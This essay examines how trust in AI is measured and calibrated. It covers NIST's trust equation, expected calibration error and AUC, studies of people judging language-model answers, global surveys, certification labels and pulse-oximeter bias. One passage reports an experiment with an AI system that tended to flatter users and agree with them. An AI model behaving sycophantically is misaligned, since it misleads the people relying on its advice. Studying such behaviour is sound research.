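| | Doctor's rating | Diagnostic program | Student's rating | Music program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
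| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |
| Total of ratings | 65 | | 44 | |

For the doctor, accuracy has a share of 9/65, or 0.138 (the draft mistakenly gives 0.12), and a sufficiency of 0.90/10, or 0.09, so it adds about 0.012 to her perceived technical trustworthiness. For the student, accuracy has a share of 9/44, or 0.205, and a sufficiency of 0.90/2, or 0.45, so the same 90 per cent accuracy adds 0.092, more than seven times as much.

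Stanton and Jensen calculate only the contribution of accuracy. Adding up all nine characteristics gives 0.074 for the diagnostic program and 0.288 for the music program. The music program is no better on any characteristic and much worse on five, yet its score is about four times as high. This is partly sensible, because a bad song does no harm. But dividing by risk also limits how high trust can go. A diagnostic program with 100 per cent on every characteristic would score only 0.1, so even the most trusting doctor, using a perfect interface, would have one chance in ten of trusting a perfect program, whereas doctors in critical care rely on imperfect tests every day.

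Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust, on which Stanton and Jensen draw, treats risk more plausibly. In it, a person takes a risk when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives, so she can rely on a good enough program even when much is at stake.

Adding up the characteristics can also understate a serious failure. The doctor gives accountability the top rating, and the program's value for it is zero, but this lowers her total by only 0.015. Under Song, Savulescu and Dunn's proposed scheme, a system that misses the threshold on any high-priority attribute fails outright, which is closer to how a careful doctor would react on learning that nobody is accountable for the program's mistakes.

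Stanton and Jensen called the equation illustrative and listed how to rate risk as an open question. NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023, in a notice that gives no reason and names no replacement. It seems to have continued studying the subject, though. *AI User Trust*, an old NIST project page kept "for historical purposes", describes the project as the foundation for newer research on measuring users' trust.

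The equation is about how much somebody will trust a system. It has no term for whether she would be right to.

### How to measure calibrated trust

In their 2004 review of research on trust in automation, which most later work cites, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much are likely to misuse it, and people who trust it too little may not use it when it would help. Researchers have since defined and measured calibration in many ways, as *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) points out, and some of those measures can make poor judgement look good.

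Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two people each decide, question by question, whether to follow it:

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 76 (95%) | 70 (87.5%) |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 18 (90%) | 5 (25%) |
| All answers followed, out of 100 | 94 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 85 |

The first user relies on the program heavily but hardly distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If she had followed 94 of its answers at random, she could have expected about 75 to be right and 19 wrong, which is almost the same as her actual result. She also made two more mistakes than she would have by always following the program. The second user relies on it less and makes seven more correct decisions. A researcher who counted only how often people followed the program, or who asked them how much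 they trusted it, would probably conclude that the first user had the better relationship with it.

If people state their confidence in each answer, researchers can use finer measures. One is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right, and average the differences:

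ECE = Σ (group size / N) × |average confidence − share right|

A low calibration error is good, but it doesn't show that a person knows which answers to reject. If 80 per cent of a program's answers are right, someone who gives every answer an 80 per cent chance of being right has an error of zero, and she still can't tell which ones are wrong.

The second measure, AUC, captures this. It is the probability that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If we treat each decision to follow as high confidence, the first user in the table has an AUC of 0.525 and the second has an AUC of 0.81.

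### What people think language models know

Steyvers and colleagues used both measures in their experiments with language models. They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

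Internal confidence in GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. This means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of about 0.59 or 0.60, so they could get very little of this information from the text.

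The choice of questions probably exaggerated participants' overconfidence. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. A person used to a chatbot that handles everyday questions well might reasonably expect higher accuracy. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the low AUC is a separate problem because it depends on which answers people doubted, not how many.

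Explanations reworded to reflect the model's confidence improved people's estimates of whether its answers were right, but not their decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 per cent. The questions were hard, and most participants lacked the knowledge to answer them. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who have another way to find the right one, such as asking a colleague or taking time to look it up.

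People may even follow worthless advice. Lab Manager's *Study shows people place too much trust in AI* describes an experiment in which participants identified targets in a simulated drone mission and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their first choices to about 50 per cent on their final ones. They got no feedback on whether they were right, so they couldn't find out that the robot's advice was random. Many people who use AI at work also get little feedback.

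### What surveys find

Surveys cover far more people but measure something much vaguer. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66 per cent used AI regularly and 83 per cent expected a wide range of benefits from it, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it.

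If 66 per cent of respondents use AI regularly and 54 per cent aren't willing to trust it, then between 20 and 54 per cent must use it regularly without being willing to trust it.

The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* says that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI". Since 46 per cent are willing, fewer than 4 per cent could be undecided, which seems very low. That majority probably includes undecided people, although having no opinion about AI systems in general is different from having thought about them and refusing to trust them.

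Trust also differed between countries. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with about two in five in advanced economies. Melbourne Business School found that half of people in Australia used AI regularly and 65 per cent expected benefits, but that trust was low. People in emerging economies also reported more AI training and knowledge, according to the school's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. Training may not be the cause of their higher trust, because people who already like AI are more likely to take a course in it, and the respondents rated their own knowledge. Online samples in poorer countries also tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population.

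In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. But people can be concerned about a system without distrusting it. A translator, for example, may worry about a program because she thinks it translates very well.

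None of these surveys can show whether trust is calibrated, because respondents answered about AI in general. "AI" includes programs that recommend music, screen for cancer or rank job applicants, and nobody should trust them all equally.

### Why people use systems they don't trust

Some people use a system they distrust because they have no choice, like the man on the ninth floor who distrusts the lift. Using an unreliable system can also be sensible. Suppose a chatbot drafts letters, a good draft saves 20 minutes, and a bad one wastes 40. Someone who thinks that 70 per cent of the drafts are good can expect to save 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2 minutes per letter. She may keep using the chatbot and still say in a survey that she doesn't trust it. If a bad letter could lose her a client, she would write it herself. On Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, she would do so because the risk is higher,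 not because she trusts the chatbot less.

This explanation assumes that people notice the bad drafts. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66 per cent relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent reported mistakes in their work due to AI. Those people may say they distrust AI, but they act much like people who trust it completely. Expressing distrust in a questionnaire is easier than checking AI output every time.

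A warning can change what people say about an AI system without much changing how they respond to its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a system that tended to flatter them and agree with them. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that it was AI, and others saw a warning about its sycophancy or about the effects of sycophancy. The notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the system's morals and performance and made them less likely to say they would use it again, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. The changes in opinion were also small. The largest was 0.18 standard deviations, and trust in the system's performance fell by 0.11, less than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest change that would matter.

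So we can't reliably infer trust from high use, or caution from low trust. This is a difficulty for policies like the EU's AI Act, which aim to increase the uptake of AI by making it trustworthy, because uptake could rise for unrelated reasons, such as price.

### Do labels raise trust?

A certification label is supposed to help people who can't examine a system themselves. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested one on 302 people who were representative of the Swiss population in age and sex. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria, and rated the same uses again as if the AI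 had received the label.

| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label raised trust most where people were most worried, but they still trusted a labelled system for a serious decision less than an unlabelled one for choosing music. The increases may also overstate the label's effect, because the same people gave ratings before and after being introduced to the label and could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A comparison group that rated everything twice without seeing a label would have helped show how much of the increase came from the label.

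The label's criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", but not accuracy. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed this and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". The label uses "fair user interaction" for matters such as treating users equally and not using their data for price discrimination. Only two of the 12 found that this matched what they had expected. An applicant who saw the label on a hiring program might well think that somebody had checked whether the program rejects qualified women.

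Other experiments have found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online study, found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system. They raised trust only among people who trusted the institution issuing them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood these seals least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also finds conflicting results in its literature review. For example, seals on shopping websites have increased trust, while one recent study of AI certification found no effect.

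The wording of a label can influence people in ways that have little to do with performance. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word made no significant difference to their judgements of three specific situations, but people who had read "trustworthy" thought the technology was easier to use and more benevolent. This gives some practical support to Ryan's objection to the phrase "trustworthy AI", because a car's software has no goodwill towards its passengers and the label can lead buyers to believe that it does.

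### Do they raise it only where it is deserved?

To find out whether labels improve calibration, researchers have to compare people's trust in good systems with their trust in bad ones. Scharowski and colleagues used imaginary systems, so they had no actual performance to compare with people's trust.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people from Germany and Austria looked at invented smart fridges and voice assistants, most of which had a traffic light label showing low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust rose with each step from red to green, as did the price people were willing to pay. Advertising slogans had no effect. People who generally trusted AI responded most strongly to the label, trusting green products more than other participants did and red products less.

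Pfeuffer assigned the lights at random. Participants knew that the lights stood for the EU's seven requirements, but not how these were combined into one colour, and they followed the lights anyway. That is encouraging if the colours are right, but participants would presumably have followed a wrong colour just as readily.

Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light. If labels are voluntary, the maker of a product that would get a red light can leave the label off and have the product treated as average. New York's bias audits have a similar weakness.

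How much a label *should* change someone's trust depends on how the auditor awards it and who applies for it. Suppose 60 of 100 systems on the market are good. The careful auditor in the table labels 90 per cent of the good systems it examines and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The lenient auditor labels 90 per cent of both.

| | Share of labelled systems that are good | Share of unlabelled systems that are good |
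|---|---|---|
| Careful auditor, everyone applies | 54 of 66 (82%) | 6 of 34 (18%) |
| Careful auditor, half of each kind apply | 27 of 33 (82%) | 33 of 67 (49%) |
| Lenient auditor, everyone applies | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

In the first row, a buyer should become much more confident on seeing the label and avoid anything without it. In the second, the label should raise confidence just as much, but its absence means little. In the third, the label means nothing. The label may look identical in all three cases, and a buyer is unlikely to know how often the auditor passes bad systems. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees seem to have understood this, because they wanted to know who awards the label, how the auditors weight the criteria, and whether the auditors have financial ties to the companies. But interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and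 colleagues, 2025) had mixed preferences between certification by a third party and by the company itself.

Experience can correct a misleading label. In a 2026 experiment, *Certified But Imperfect*, Wischnewski and colleagues had 644 people use an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The systems varied in reliability, and only some had a certificate. Before use, average trust was 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which is a software vendor's summary and so not the best evidence. People also planned to be slightly less vigilant with a certified system. After they had used the systems, reliability affected their trust most, and the certificate no longer affected it directly. A certified system that worked badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, but the certificate also helped users of unreliable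 systems accept correct advice more often.

On this evidence, a certificate raises trust in good and bad systems alike until people can see for themselves how well the system works. A laboratory technician can do that within a week, but a job applicant who sees only her own rejection can't. Certificates therefore have the most lasting influence on the people least able to check them.

### Regulation and trust

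In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent thought AI regulation necessary, while Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 43 per cent considered the current rules adequate. This shows a demand for rules, but not that new rules would make people trust AI more. To test that, researchers could tell randomly chosen people about a law and compare their trust, or better still their behaviour, with that of people who hadn't heard about it. Participants would still be reacting to a description of the law, and researchers can't study how people react to the EU AI Act's high-risk duties in practice until those duties start to apply.

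Regulation could even reduce trust. Stanton and Jensen summarise an argument by the legal scholars Claire Hill and Erin O'Hara, who distinguish trusting *that* a party will do something from trusting *in* that party. A patient may be sure that a company monitors its diagnostic program, because the law requires it and the fines are large. She may also infer that the company wouldn't bother otherwise, and so think less of it. This hardly affects safety as long as the company does monitor the program, but it matters more when something happens that lawmakers didn't foresee and the patient has to depend on the company's good sense.

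The study of seals also suggests that the EU's AI Act may mainly reassure people who already trust its regulators.

### When is it reasonable to distrust a certified system?

Some people who don't trust regulators have good reasons. The philosopher Naomi Scheman argued in 2001 that people whom institutions have treated unjustly can be right to withhold trust from those institutions' experts, even when the experts are correct. These people can't inspect the evidence themselves, so they have to judge by how the institution has treated them.

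A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. American regulators had cleared such devices for decades when, in 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared the devices' readings with blood tests. Among patients whose readings looked acceptable, dangerously low oxygen was about three times as common in Black patients as in white patients. A Black patient would therefore have had good reason to distrust the device's readings of her own oxygen, even though regulators had cleared it.

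A certificate can be accurate and still mislead a minority. Suppose an auditor finds that a diagnostic program is right for 95 per cent of patients, and 5 per cent of the patients in the test belong to a particular ethnic group. If the program is right for 97 per cent of everyone else, it is right for only 57 per cent of that group. Without a separate figure, the certificate is of little use to members of the group, and auditors often leave small groups out. For these patients, the last row of the table on auditors may be the correct one, since nobody checked how accurate the program is for them.

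History is evidence about the process. If a hospital has ignored a community's complaints before, members of that community have reason to think it would also miss, or ignore, a program that fails them. A patient from another community, with different experiences, may reasonably trust the same certified program without disagreeing with them about the measurements.

Distrust can also improve people's thinking. Stanton and Jensen describe experiments in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must work out the rule behind them. Most people guess "add two" and test only sequences that fit their guess, so they never discover that any rising sequence is allowed. People who were naturally less trusting, or whom the researchers had put in a distrustful frame of mind, were more likely to try sequences that broke their own rule. Similarly, a distrustful patient could ask how often the program is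 wrong for people like her, which the certificate might never have prompted anyone to ask.

One objection to this defence of distrust is that a new program from a new company may have nothing to do with the old mistreatment. This has some force, but the same hospital often buys the program, chooses the threshold and handles complaints, and a program trained on the hospital's records may repeat its old decisions.

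A more serious objection is that general distrust is no better calibrated than general trust. A patient who rejects every AI diagnosis has an AUC of 0.5, the same as a patient who accepts every one. Her distrust can be reasonable on the evidence she has and still harm her health, because if the program is good, she will miss correct diagnoses. People who have received worse care in the past could then receive worse care again, this time partly because of their own refusals.

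That is a reason to give her better evidence rather than a friendlier label. A hospital could publish the program's results for her group, along with the number of patients behind them, and let the community help choose who checks the figures. If there are too few patients for a reliable figure, the hospital should say so. In the meantime, it could have a doctor read her scan independently of the program, so she can get a diagnosis without first having to trust it.
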